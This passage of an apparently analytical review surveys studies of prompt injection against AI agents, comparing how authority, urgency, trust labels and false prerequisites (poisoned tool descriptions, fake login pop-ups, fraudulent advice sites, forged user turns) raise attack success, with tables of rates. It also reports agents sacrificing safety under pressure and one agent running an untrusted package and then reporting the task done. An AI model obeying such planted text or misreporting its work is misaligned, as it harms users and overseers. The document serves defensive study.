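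Training seemed to affect how models handled the formal ranking. GPT-4o remarked that the instructions conflicted in 12.0% of its responses, and GPT-4o-mini did in 2.2%. In those responses, each model followed only the lower-ranked requirement less than 1% of the time. When the two Llama models noted a conflict, they followed only the lower-ranked requirement 38% and 50% of the time. Geng and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training.

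*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable figures for Meta's Llama models. With short prompts, Llama-3.1-70B satisfied the system's requirement in 14.2% of all responses, the CEO's in 42.5%, the better-credentialled source's in 54.8% and the majority's in 52.4%. It thus followed expertise slightly more often than majority opinion, as did the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages include responses that satisfied neither requirement, so the 50% benchmark doesn't apply to them.

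### What happens inside the model

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) had earlier examined Llama-3.1-8B's activations to see how it resolves such conflicts, using an expanded set of 120,000 prompts. Linear probes could predict which requirement the response would satisfy before the model generated any text. The signal was strong by about the tenth layer. The pattern that predicted the outcome of system/user conflicts differed from the patterns for rank, expertise and majority opinion, which resembled one another. So this model doesn't seem to represent the authority of system prompts, CEOs and majorities on a single scale.

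Zeng also estimated how much the words of each requirement pushed the model towards its first output token. The two requirements pushed in opposite directions in 25.6% of system/user prompts and 16.4% of majority/minority prompts. The higher-ranked side won 10.9% of the system/user conflicts and 71.7% of the majority/minority conflicts. (The paper's table gives these last two figures as shares of all prompts, but only 16.4% of majority/minority prompts had a conflict, so they are presumably shares of the conflicts.) The model thus registered conflicts more often in system/user prompts, but seldom resolved them in the system prompt's favour.

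Zeng then tried to make the model obey its system prompt by adding the difference between the two kinds of conflict to the model's activations. This made the model follow instructions more closely, whoever had given them, and some of the effect resembled that of a random change. The trial used a single question about China's capital, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the finding that the model handles formal and social rank separately. If that is generally true, training a model to respect formal rank may do little to change how it responds to a sentence that invokes an expert or a majority.

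Zeng warns that weak enforcement of system instructions leaves models vulnerable to prompt injections written in authoritative language. That may be right, but the prompts tested contained no tools or planted text, and the estimate covers only the first token of each response.

### Prestige and procedure

A sentence can also state a procedure, such as whose decision is final, without appealing to anyone's prestige. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, compared the effects of credentials and stated procedure. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, each rated the sentiment of a film review. Each copy then learned its own status and its partner's, saw its partner's rating and could revise its own. When the copies differed only in their credentials, the lower-status copy moved towards its partner's rating just 6 percentage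 points more often than the higher-status copy did, a gap that could easily be chance (p = .23). When the prompt made one copy the senior expert and team leader, and stated that its judgment took precedence over the junior trainee's, the trainee deferred in 59% of trials and the leader in 24%, a 35-point gap far too large to put down to chance.

The successful version combined an impressive title with the statement of precedence, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of procedure. Part of the gap also came from the leader's reluctance to move. An outsider who plants text can claim a high rank for the sender but can't easily convince the agent that the agent itself is a trainee.

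When the models differed in ability, higher status reduced deference only in the stronger one. Barkett paired GPT-4.1 nano with the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which deferred in about 78% of trials whatever its status. Giving GPT-4.1 nano the higher status cut its own deference to 37%, leaving a 41-point gap between the models, the largest in the study. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had the higher status, both models deferred about 75% of the time.

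An earlier test suggests something similar. In the 2025 version of their paper, Geng and colleagues added a sentence telling the model which requirement to follow if the two conflicted. This improved obedience, though inconsistently, and did so much more when they also labelled the requirements so that the sentence could refer to them clearly. Moving the sentence between the system message and the user's message made little difference. Stating clearly which requirement took precedence thus had more effect than the formal rank of the message containing the statement. However, both messages were legitimate places for instructions, and the researchers did not test the sentence in a tool result.

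Claims of prior approval have had mixed results. In a second version of their attack, Chang, Jun and Lee planted a made-up seven-turn conversation in which the user appeared to authorise the extra request. Without forged markers, this raised average success on AgentDojo from 5.2% to 20.0% compared with the plain instruction, but lowered it on InjecAgent from 15.1% to 7.7%. With forged markers, adding the conversation raised success by about seven points on both, compared with the markers alone. The conversation also made the request seem necessary and broke it into harmless-looking steps, so the gains may not be due to the claimed approval. The comparison does suggest that a claim of approval works more reliably when the text also appears to come from the person who supposedly gave it.

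On balance, an attacker probably gains more from text that describes a procedure, or that seems to come from the user, than from an impressive title. The evidence that procedure works better than prestige comes mostly from conversations with nothing at stake, in which the model chose between two formats or adjusted a rating. Shortening a blog post because a supposed CEO wants it shorter harms nobody, but agents may weigh a title or a stated rule quite differently when the next step is to send a file or make a payment. The experiments with forged markers and false user declarations did involve such actions, but they varied who seemed to be speaking, not how important the speaker claimed to be.

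## Why agents act on a false prerequisite

An attacker who uses a false prerequisite doesn't need more authority than the user, because an agent can take the supposedly necessary step while trying to do what the user asked. For example, an agent that believes the mailbox notice sees no conflict between the user's instruction and the attacker's.

Agents constantly run into real obstacles, such as cookie banners, expired sessions and missing software packages, and developers build them to get past these. An agent that stopped at every one would finish few tasks. The steps in a false prerequisite also seldom look like the harmful requests that models learn to refuse, since agents routinely press buttons to continue and sign in to accounts.

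In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a login as the false prerequisite. They copied real web pages and added a pop-up that presented signing in as a condition for continuing, even where the user's task didn't require it. The pop-up's button led to a login page that the researchers controlled, and the attack succeeded only if the agent entered the user's private information there. The success rate averaged 86% across language models and 79% across agent designs, although the attacker knew neither the user's task nor which model was running. Guo and colleagues point out that the pop-up only adds a login to the start of the agent's plan, because requesting private data at that stage would expose the attack. The request comes later, when it looks like part of signing in.

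Agents can make similar compromises without an attacker. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes harmless requests that combine high urgency with a resource deadlock, so the agent can't reach its goal by permitted means. Agents then sacrificed safety to reach the goal and justified the violation as a necessary compromise for the user's benefit.

### A threshold for taking the step

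A small model helps to separate the claims that a planted notice can make. It is an illustration and not a finding: the numbers are invented, and a language model need not calculate anything like them. Let $q$ be the chance that the notice is genuine, $B$ the benefit of clearing a real blocker, and $L$ the loss if the notice is false. The agent complies if the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss:

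$$qB > (1-q)L, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad q > \frac{L}{L+B}.$$

Suppose that acting on a false notice would lose the agent 40 points ($L = 40$) and clearing a real blocker would gain it only 10 ($B = 10$), perhaps because it could easily finish the task another way. The agent should then comply only if it is at least 80% sure that the notice is genuine. If the whole task seems to depend on the step, and the step seems nearly harmless, the figures might instead be $B = 90$ and $L = 10$. The threshold then falls to 10%, so the agent could comply even if it thought the notice was probably fake. Raising the benefit alone would have lowered the threshold to about 31%, and reducing the loss alone to 50%.

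A deadline works differently, by discouraging agents from checking a notice before they act on it. Agents can often check, for example by scrolling down to see whether the older messages load. If a reliable check reduces the expected value of the outcome by $c$, checking first is worth $qB - c$, which is better than complying at once whenever $c < (1-q)L$. A deadline makes the delay seem more harmful and so raises $c$. If the agent has no way to check the notice's claim, it can't take this option.

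| Claim in the notice | Main effect in the model |
|---|---|
| It comes from the mail service (trust framing) | Raises $q$ |
| Older messages won't load without this step (false prerequisite) | Raises $B$ |
| The step is routine or changes nothing | Lowers $L$ |
| The step must happen within minutes | Raises $c$, and $B$ if delay would be costly |

The terms aren't independent, because an extravagant claim about the stakes may make the notice less believable and so lower $q$. The model also leaves out authorisation, which matters because even a real blocker may require a step the user never agreed to.

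Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, explain why better judgement can't always solve the problem. They imagine two situations that look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can, one where the step is appropriate and one where an attacker has produced the same appearance. The agent must take the step with the same probability $p$ in both, so it falls for the attack with probability $p$ and blocks the legitimate step with probability $1-p$. Reducing one error increases the other by the same amount. Their proof doesn't show that such pairs always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify. The mailbox notice doesn't belong to such a pair, since the agent could expose it by scrolling.

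They also tested attacks that mostly target $B$. One model wrote emails to persuade an email assistant to send a message that the user had not authorised, and rewrote them after each refusal. When told to rely on arguments such as the harm of doing nothing, and not to invent quotations or prior agreement, the attacking model succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 79.0% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret because the attacking model often broke these rules and claimed that the user had agreed. The same approach rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but attacks on that model succeeded in 96.7% of cases when the attacker could forge evidence of the user's approval, so a claim of need isn't the most effective tactic against every model.

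### Necessity and time pressure

Lu and colleagues' urgency strategy mixed false prerequisites with deadlines and threats. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested these elements more separately, using manipulative designs like those on commercial websites. Its "urgency" category covers countdown timers and claims of scarcity. "Forced action" covers false prerequisites, such as a seemingly required account that a shopper can avoid creating. "Obstruction" makes the user's preferred route harder to follow. The table shows how often each design achieved its purpose on websites the researchers generated.

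| Agent | Urgency | Forced action | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 72.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 66.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.3% | 58.3% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 65.0% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 45.5% | 91.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 85.7% |
| Human participants | 22.7% | 33.8% | 44.0% |

Time pressure worked better than false prerequisites against four of the six agents, which suggests that necessity is not always the stronger claim. However, the two categories used different tasks. Many urgency designs steer the agent towards one product when it already has to choose among several, while a false prerequisite has to get it to do something extra. An attacker who plants a notice usually has the harder problem of getting the agent to take an action that the task doesn't include.

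Agents also resisted time pressure more easily after a warning. When Cuvin and colleagues added a second model to identify manipulative elements, urgency designs succeeded less than a fifth as often as before. The improvement was smaller for designs that take several steps to get around. Time pressure may therefore work mainly on agents that have no reason to be suspicious, while an apparent obstacle may remain a practical problem even after a warning.

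A deadline affects a language model mainly through its wording. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports that negotiating agents closed more deals when every turn included a short reminder to act urgently than when they saw how many seconds were left. The reminder contained less information about time but was easier to act on. A false prerequisite is also easy to act on, because it specifies the next action.

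Phishing emails can work without sounding very alarming. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave six email agents phishing messages from public collections, and the agents detected every one and complied with none. The researchers then had a model improve its instructions for writing such emails, based on each agent's responses. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed detections, compliance and classification errors, Qwen3.7-Plus's score rose from 0.12 with the unimproved synthetic emails to 0.95 with the improved ones. The scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed comparatively little. In the published example, a supposed colleague on a shared software project needs an access token to finish setting up a connection. The email mentions a date the following week, but the request reads mostly as the next step in work already under way. The model that annotated the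 email identified commitment as the strongest cue.

### A tool described as a required step

An attacker can also place a false prerequisite in a tool's description. WebMCP is a new protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to an agent, so the agent can call a checkout function instead of clicking through the checkout pages. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has compromised a third-party script on the page, such as advertising code, and uses it to add or replace tools.

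The researchers gave agents four tasks: saving an article, sending a sales report, buying the items in a basket and updating a graphics driver. None of the tasks required the added tool. The attack succeeded if the agent called the tool, which immediately sent task data to the attacker.

| Description of the added tool | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
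| Neutral statement of what it does | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Required step, with an order to call it before a legitimate tool | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% |
| Similar order in a long text about compliance | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% |
| Official-looking label or reference to a policy | 18% | 0% | 32% | 17% |
| Milder claim that a later tool needs it | 8% | 30% | 0% | 13% |

Agents completed 81% of the tasks both with the neutral tool and with the one described as a required step. The user would therefore see much the same results, even though agents with the second tool had often sent data to the attacker.

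The order to call the tool worked best early in the task. It succeeded in 82% of runs when the tool appeared before any sensitive data had entered the agent's context, 62% when it appeared after the data had entered but before the final action, and 28% when it appeared immediately before the final action. This may be because a prerequisite matters less when little is left for it to block. The agent may also have settled on a sequence of tools by then, which would make a late addition less effective.

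The weak result for official-looking labels suggests that claiming authority does little unless the claim makes the tool part of the workflow. Padding the order with 1,203 words of compliance language also lowered the average, and Claude never called the padded version in 40 runs. Lee and colleagues suggest that the padding may have deterred Claude.

The comparison with the neutral tool doesn't isolate the effect of claiming that a tool is necessary. The neutral tool's description contained no instruction, so the agents had no reason to call it. The successful version both contained a direct order and presented the tool as a standard step, and either could have caused the effect. The milder version, which explained the supposed dependency without an order, reached only 13%. A plain order with no claim of necessity would have been a better comparison.

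The tools' names also differed between conditions, and names mattered. The paper is inconsistent about one condition, which reached 39%. In one place, the tool's description warns that skipping the tool will cause later problems. In another, the tool has only a plausible business name and no manipulated description. The paper is also inconsistent about the milder prerequisite, which the results table labels as a test of the tool's title.

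In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues kept a business-like name fixed and changed one field at a time. The description with the order succeeded in 93% of runs on average. A label marking the tool as read-only, which would lower $L$ in the threshold model, succeeded in 87%. The same label succeeded in only 6% of runs under another name in the main experiment. The separate experiment used a single task, and its results for individual models are all multiples of 20%, so each model probably had very few runs. These differences between the experiments make it risky to rank the framings by their percentages.

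### Optional steps presented as required

A false prerequisite is more convincing when it comes from a source that has already been useful. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a fraudulent website for each of 56 simulated company tasks. They tested coding agents, which can run programs and use company systems as well as browse. Each site had five pages of correct advice, and the agent could confirm each piece by trying it. A sixth page then presented a harmful action as the next step.

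The action was always a real function of the company's system, such as deleting records or sending a letter. Xu and colleagues call their technique "necessity redefinition" because the page presents an optional function as a required one. One task was a travel reimbursement that needed only internal approval, with payment the next day. The page made it seem that same-day payment, before a cut-off time, required sending an outside travel company a letter in the finance department's name. The agent could not verify the cut-off or the consequence of missing it. Every task could be completed without the harmful action, so the real value of $B$ was small or zero.

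The attack succeeded in 85.7% of the tasks for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, 67.9% for ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash and 60.7% for Qwen Code with Qwen3.7-Plus. Success required a change on the company server, so an agent's own report didn't count. But each agent had up to two attempts per task, and one success was enough. If the attempts were independent, Codex's rate for a single attempt would be between 62% and 86%.

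Earlier help accounted for much of this. Without the five useful pages, the attack worked on Codex in 25.0% of tasks, barely more than the 23.2% for an older method that fits an instruction to the surrounding page. With the five pages, the rates were 85.7% and 32.1%. The Codex results fit the threshold model, in which $q$ multiplies $B$, so a large claimed benefit has little effect unless the source is credible. On ZCode, the necessity framing had the same 12.5-point advantage with and without help, so those results don't show this interaction.

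Xu and colleagues also removed one element of the final page at a time.

| Version of the attack | Codex | ZCode |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85.7% | 67.9% |
| Without references to policy | 12.5% | 41.0% |
| Without warnings of loss or failure | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| Without a deadline | 21.0% | 48.0% |
| Without the offer of a shorter route | 27.0% | 54.0% |
| Without official branding | 29.0% | 43.0% |

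Removing the policy language weakened the attack most, but removing the deadline also weakened it a lot. The two versions differ by about five tasks for Codex and four for ZCode, so the experiment doesn't establish that policy language is much more important than the deadline. The five reductions for Codex add up to far more than 85.7 points, so the elements depended on one another. The researchers never removed the claim of necessity itself, but policy language and warnings of failure both support it, so the effect of removing them is indirect evidence that the claim matters.

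In one case, the agent had already completed its task, connecting two systems and delivering all the required data, when the site falsely presented a change of operating mode as mandatory. The agent downloaded and ran an untrusted package, then reported that everything was done. It could have compared the notice with its own successful result, but it treated the new step as part of the job.

The agents didn't seem to weigh the possible loss very carefully either. Across all three agents, the attack succeeded in 18 of 24 tasks where the harmful action was an irreversible deletion, compared with 14 of 24 where it weakened security protections. Xu and colleagues think requests to weaken protections conflict more openly with authorisation rules. In the threshold model, the decision depends on how large $L$ appears, and deleting records can look like routine cleanup.

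An agent's drive to complete tasks may also matter. GLM-5.1, an older version of ZCode's model, acted on the false prerequisite in 25.0% of the tasks, compared with 67.9% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Xu and colleagues found that the older model checked more on its own and refused suspicious actions more often, while the newer one moved through the steps more efficiently.

### From a description to a real action

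Agents most commonly connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. The agent's software loads each tool's description into the model's context, often as part of the system prompt. An outsider who publishes a tool can therefore place text much closer to the operator's instructions than someone who writes a web page or an email. Security researchers call a description with planted instructions a poisoned tool description.

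A poisoned tool can influence an agent that never calls it. In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote tool descriptions that led agents to call a different, legitimate tool with greater privileges. A monitor that looked only for calls to suspicious tools would miss this attack. The method succeeded in up to 84.2% of cases, though that figure is for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the success rate for Qwen3-32B from 28.8% to 69.9%, perhaps because a model that plans more has more chances to include the planted step.

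A model's harmful tool call does harm only if the software carries it out, and it may not. For this reason, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran the tools in their study, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. They combined 12 software set-ups with 18 models and 45 attacks, and placed a secret in the agent's files. Of the 9,215 combinations that produced a verdict, 2,113 (22.9%) were vulnerable.

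| Strongest evidence of harm | Combinations | Share of vulnerable combinations |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the harmful tool call | 1,371 | 64.9% |
| The attacker's server received a request without the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
| The attacker's server received the secret | 255 | 12.1% |

Poisoned descriptions led to a confirmed leak of the secret in just under 3% of all combinations with a verdict. This figure understates the danger, because in 1,067 of the 1,371 cases in the first row the agent called one of the attacker's own tools. In this test, those tools recorded the call without contacting the server. In another 290 cases, the agent read a planted file, which needed no network connection.

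The most successful descriptions named a legitimate tool, gave a specific destination for the data and included a justification. Shaikh and Montaruli say the transcripts are consistent with models treating the instruction as a prerequisite for the user's task, but they did not examine the models' internals to confirm this. Descriptions in Chinese or German that presented the leak as a mandatory compliance step succeeded in 66.0% of cases, compared with 3.3% for attacks that relied on forged marks of authority in the protocol. The researchers attribute the higher rate to weaker safety training in languages other than English, though the claim that the step was mandatory may also have contributed.

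Attack success rates varied widely by model, from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. GPT-5.5 was vulnerable in 12.4% of the combinations, far below the 85.7% that Xu and colleagues recorded for the same model in Codex. The gap may partly reflect the different tasks and the two attempts that Xu and colleagues allowed, but their attacker also fitted the false prerequisite to the job and gave the agent five pieces of good advice before stating it.

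## How much the wording adds to a plain instruction

If an attack succeeds in 60% of trials but a plain instruction would have succeeded in 55%, the attack's wording adds very little. To measure what a framing adds, researchers have to change only the wording and keep the model, task and requested action the same. The natural comparison is neutral framing, meaning the same planted instruction with no claim of authority, need or benefit. Few studies include this comparison. Lee and colleagues, for example, used a neutral tool description, but it contained no instruction.

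### Four wordings of one instruction

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tried four wordings of a planted instruction on an agent running GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The 20 scenarios were ordinary office tasks, such as listing the week's meetings or summarising a financial report. The attacker wanted the agent to leak calendar data or files, redirect email, change access rights or delete data. The planted text came at the end of the first tool's output. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in a real tool call.

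The neutral version was a short note asking the agent to send the information to the target as well. The authority version looked like a system update, cancelled earlier instructions and demanded that the agent act immediately, before replying to the user. The helpful version claimed that the extra step would make the response more complete. The role version told the agent that it was now in a mode that relays data.

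| Wording | Successes out of 20 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 | 25% | 11% to 47% |
| Helpful | 11 | 55% | 34% to 74% |
| Authority and urgency | 12 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| Assigned role | 15 | 75% | 53% to 89% |

The agent reached the planted text in 18 of 20 trials with both the neutral and the authority wording, so the 35-point gap between them arose from how it responded to the text. But the gap could still be due to chance. The two wordings had 17 successes in 40 trials. If wording made no difference, those 17 would fall at random between two groups of 20, usually in a split close to 9 and 8. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 and 5, in either direction, is

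$$p = 2\sum_{k=12}^{17}\frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{20}{17-k}}{\binom{40}{17}} \approx 0.054.$$

This result narrowly misses the conventional significance threshold of $p < 0.05$. One more success (13 against 5) would have lowered $p$ to about 0.02, and one fewer (11 against 5) would have raised it to about 0.11. When Rashidi reran the authority wording with a higher limit on the agent's turns, it succeeded 13 times.

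The size of the effect is even less certain. The true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 58 points, based on a common approximation that is slightly less strict than the exact test above. Rashidi calculates that a study would need 28 trials per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a 35-point gap.

Rashidi compared the other wordings only with authority, and none of those differences was significant. However, the assigned role succeeded 15 times and the neutral note 5 times, a difference that remains significant ($p$ of about 0.004) after correcting for all six possible comparisons. Wording therefore did affect this agent, but the study doesn't show that authority or urgency was what mattered. The authority version combined both framings with an order to drop earlier instructions, and the helpful version had only one fewer success without claiming any authority. Each framing was also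 tested with only one phrasing, so a different phrasing might have done better or worse.

The authority wording did not work in any of the 20 trials on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku called no tools in 9 of them, so the text never reached it, and in the other 11 it did not act on the text. Rashidi did not test the other wordings on Haiku.

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* describes a 2026 simulation in which agents received identical attack text through channels with different trust labels. Grok 4.7 obeyed in all six episodes when the channel was labelled as trusted and in none of six when it was labelled as a peer's. The difference is statistically significant despite the small sample ($p$ of about 0.002). Because the label was separate from the attack text, the result suggests what a trust framing could achieve if the agent fully believed it, but not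 how often an outsider can make an agent believe one.

### Persuasion on copies of real websites

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, planted text in copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They combined seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini with five techniques for manipulating language models, such as supplying ready-made reasoning steps. They tested all 35 combinations on 18 tasks, which gave 630 runs for each of six models. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the planted button or link, which happened in 25% of runs overall, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

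The researchers report each principle's share of the 948 successes. They tried each principle in 540 runs, so these shares can be converted into success rates.

| Principle | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof (others have done it) | 172 | 31.9% |
| Consistency (the agent has done it before) | 170 | 31.5% |
| Reciprocity (a favour in return) | 134 | 24.8% |
| Authority | 130 | 24.1% |
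| Scarcity (limited time or access) | 130 | 24.1% |
| Liking (friendliness or praise) | 113 | 20.9% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 99 | 18.3% |

Authority and scarcity, the principles closest to trust and urgency framing, were slightly less successful than the average principle. Authority did better against some models and was the most successful principle against DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B.

TRAP has no neutral condition, so it can show which principles worked better but not how much any of them added to a plain instruction. The principles also overlap, since nearly all the sample messages present the click as a way to reach some content or finish the task, whether the voice is an administrator's or a friend's. A false prerequisite, or something close to one, may therefore have contributed to the success of every principle.

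An order to ignore previous instructions was the weakest of the five manipulation techniques, at 14.6%, while strings of odd characters reached 30.7%. Rashidi's authority wording includes such an order, which may therefore have added little.

Where and how the message appeared mattered more than the persuasion principle it used. Korgul and colleagues tested the same 35 messages as buttons and as links on one email task. Buttons succeeded in 46% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, and links in 6% to 9%. On the LinkedIn copy, three open models followed planted text in 52% of cases when it was in the "About" section of a profile and 4% when it was in a random post. The gap arose partly because the tasks involved examining that person's profile, so the agent had a reason to read the section closely.

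Tailoring the message to the task had a smaller but still substantial effect. The researchers changed no more than a fifth of the text, for example by replacing a general mention of "content" with the details of a meeting. Across the six models, success rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task. The researchers call these the two most vulnerable tasks, which is hard to reconcile with untailored rates so far below the benchmark's average.

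Rashidi also found that the authority wording succeeded in 60% of trials when it was in the first tool's output, 20% when it was in the second's and 10% when it was in the third's. The rate fell mainly because the agent had often finished the task before it reached the later tools.

### The effect of adding any text

A framed message is usually longer than a plain one, and the extra length might itself draw a model's attention to the instruction. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, tested for this with nonsense text. They gave five open models user messages that each contained two harmless but contradictory instructions, such as arguing that remote work improves productivity and arguing that it reduces it. They placed a short phrase before the second instruction and recorded how often the model followed only that instruction.

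With no added phrase, the models followed only the second instruction in 3.8% of cases and usually attempted both. Nonsense text raised this to 26.3%, and meaningful phrases raised it to 46.9%. About half of the increase therefore came from adding any text, even nonsense. This is a concern for studies that compare a framed message with a bare instruction, including Rashidi's, where the authority wording was more than twice as long as the neutral note.

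The 400 meaningful phrases averaged eight words and covered 13 strategies. Averaged over the five models, claims to hold a position of power over the model succeeded in 62.1% of cases, distress and urgency in 51.9%, and endorsement by some authority in 44.9%. These rates are about 36, 26 and 19 points higher than the rate for nonsense text. The models largely agreed on which strategies were strongest, but the success rates of individual phrases varied widely, from below 11% for the ten least effective to between 74% and 85% for the ten most effective.

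Social proof reached only 26.1%, no better than nonsense, although it was the most successful principle in TRAP. In *Control Illusion*, the opinion of a majority of experts had also been more persuasive than a CEO's rank. These messages differ despite their similar labels. Geng, Abend and colleagues told the model that other AI assistants could do the task, which gives it little reason to prefer one instruction over another. TRAP used the claim that other people had finished the same task by taking the requested step. A label such as "social proof" or "authority" is a poor guide to how well a message will work.

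The models in this experiment had no tools, and both instructions came from the user, so following either one was legitimate. The results therefore show what makes a model more likely to follow an instruction it has no reason to refuse. An agent that reads an unexpected request in an email should have a reason to refuse it.

### One sentence against a paragraph

Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, asked models to grade 144 student and research papers, some of which contained hidden text demanding full marks. They compared a one-sentence version of this text, which told the model to ignore earlier instructions, with a paragraph that claimed absolute authority over all other instructions and demanded a perfect score on every criterion.

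Across about 40,000 gradings, planted text raised the scores given by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 by an average of 2.6 percentage points. The long version had more than twice the effect of the short one, but both effects were small. The main exception was Gemini 3 Pro, whose scores rose by more than 10 points when the long version appeared at the beginning or middle of the longer papers. GPT-4o mini's scores rose by nearly 20 points on average, and the long version was up to six times as effective as the short one.

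The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of claiming authority, because the long paragraph was also more specific and told the model not to mention the message. The researchers did not test an equally long paragraph that claimed no authority. Extra length alone might explain some of the difference, as nonsense text did in the study by Geng, Abend and colleagues.

An attacker doesn't always need more forceful wording. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to find text that would make an assistant store a false memory about its user. The instructions for the search suggested fake system data and corrections from an administrator, among other ideas. The search instead produced a brief, polite request in the user's voice, placed after a forged marker for the end of the document. Attacks in this study planted false memories in GPT-5.5 in up to 99.8%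 of cases. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that planted text works best when a model represents it as coming from the user.

### Authority and urgency tested separately

*Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) tested authority and urgency separately on agents with tools, but put the wording in the user's own request rather than in planted text. Three Qwen3 models received 52 harmful requests in Korean, each with different opening phrases. In the main test, urgency produced the highest rates of safety violations on all three models, at 5.8%, 10.3% and 15.4%, compared with 0%, 1.9% and 5.1% for neutral requests.

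However, the urgent requests also told the agent to leave procedural checks until later. Kim therefore removed this instruction, did the same for authority, and compared both with neutral phrases of similar length. Across the three models, urgency led to violations in 33 of 468 episodes, against 17 for its control, and authority led to 30, against 23 for its control. The urgency difference was not statistically significant on any individual model, and the authority difference was significant only on Qwen3-14B ($p = 0.031$, uncorrected for multiple tests). The urgency control also asked the agent to review the request calmly, which may have made it more cautious than a truly neutral phrase would have.

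### Persuasion in chat

Two other large experiments tested persuasion in ordinary chat, where a user tries to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, asking it either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic. They tested each of Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion. Overall, the model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

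In the authority prompt, the user said a famous AI developer had told them the model would help. The control prompt attributed the same assurance to a man who knew nothing about AI. Compliance rose from 31.9% with the control to 72.4% with the authority prompt for the insult request, and from 4.7% to 95.2% for the drug request. Mentioning the man's ignorance could have made the model less likely to comply, so a neutral control might have produced a smaller gap.

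Compliance also varied widely among the control prompts. For the lidocaine request, it was 0.7% with the control for commitment and 99.9% with the control for liking, although both asked for the same information. The choice of "neutral" wording can therefore matter more than the persuasion being tested. Running each prompt 1,000 times gives a precise estimate for that prompt but is weak evidence about other ways of making the same appeal. When Meincke and colleagues added other insults and drugs, for a total of 70,000 conversations, the average gain fell from 39 points to 28.

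A follow-up used newer models and a more systematic choice of requests. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash about six regulated substances in 126,000 conversations. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Authority raised it from 25% to 35%, and scarcity, here a countdown to a system restart, raised it from 54% to 63%.

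### The effects side by side

The table gives the results for authority and for urgency or its nearest equivalent. It leaves out the grading study, which measured changes in scores and had no neutral injection.

| Study | Setting | Model | Framing | Neutral or control rate | Framed rate | Trials per wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashidi | Agent, planted text | GPT-4o mini | Authority and urgency | 25% | 60% | 20 |
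| Korgul and colleagues | Agent, planted text | Six models | Authority | Not tested | 24.1% | 540 |
| Korgul and colleagues | Agent, planted text | Six models | Scarcity | Not tested | 24.1% | 540 |
| Kim | Agent, user's harmful request | Three Qwen3 models | Authority | 4.9% | 6.4% | 468 |
| Kim | Agent, user's harmful request | Three Qwen3 models | Urgency | 3.6% | 7.1% | 468 |
| Geng, Abend and colleagues | Chat, harmless conflict | Five open models | Claim of status | 26.3% (nonsense text) | 62.1% | About 15,000 framed, 5,000 control |
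| Geng, Abend and colleagues | Chat, harmless conflict | Five open models | Distress and urgency | 26.3% (nonsense text) | 51.9% | About 15,000 framed, 5,000 control |
| Meincke and colleagues, 2025 | Chat, objectionable request | GPT-4o mini | Authority | 18% | 84% | 2,000 |
| Meincke and colleagues, 2025 | Chat, objectionable request | GPT-4o mini | Scarcity | 31% | 81% | 2,000 |
| Meincke and colleagues, 2026 | Chat, objectionable request | Three newer models | Authority | 25% | 35% | 9,000 |
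| Meincke and colleagues, 2026 | Chat, objectionable request | Three newer models | Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9,000 |

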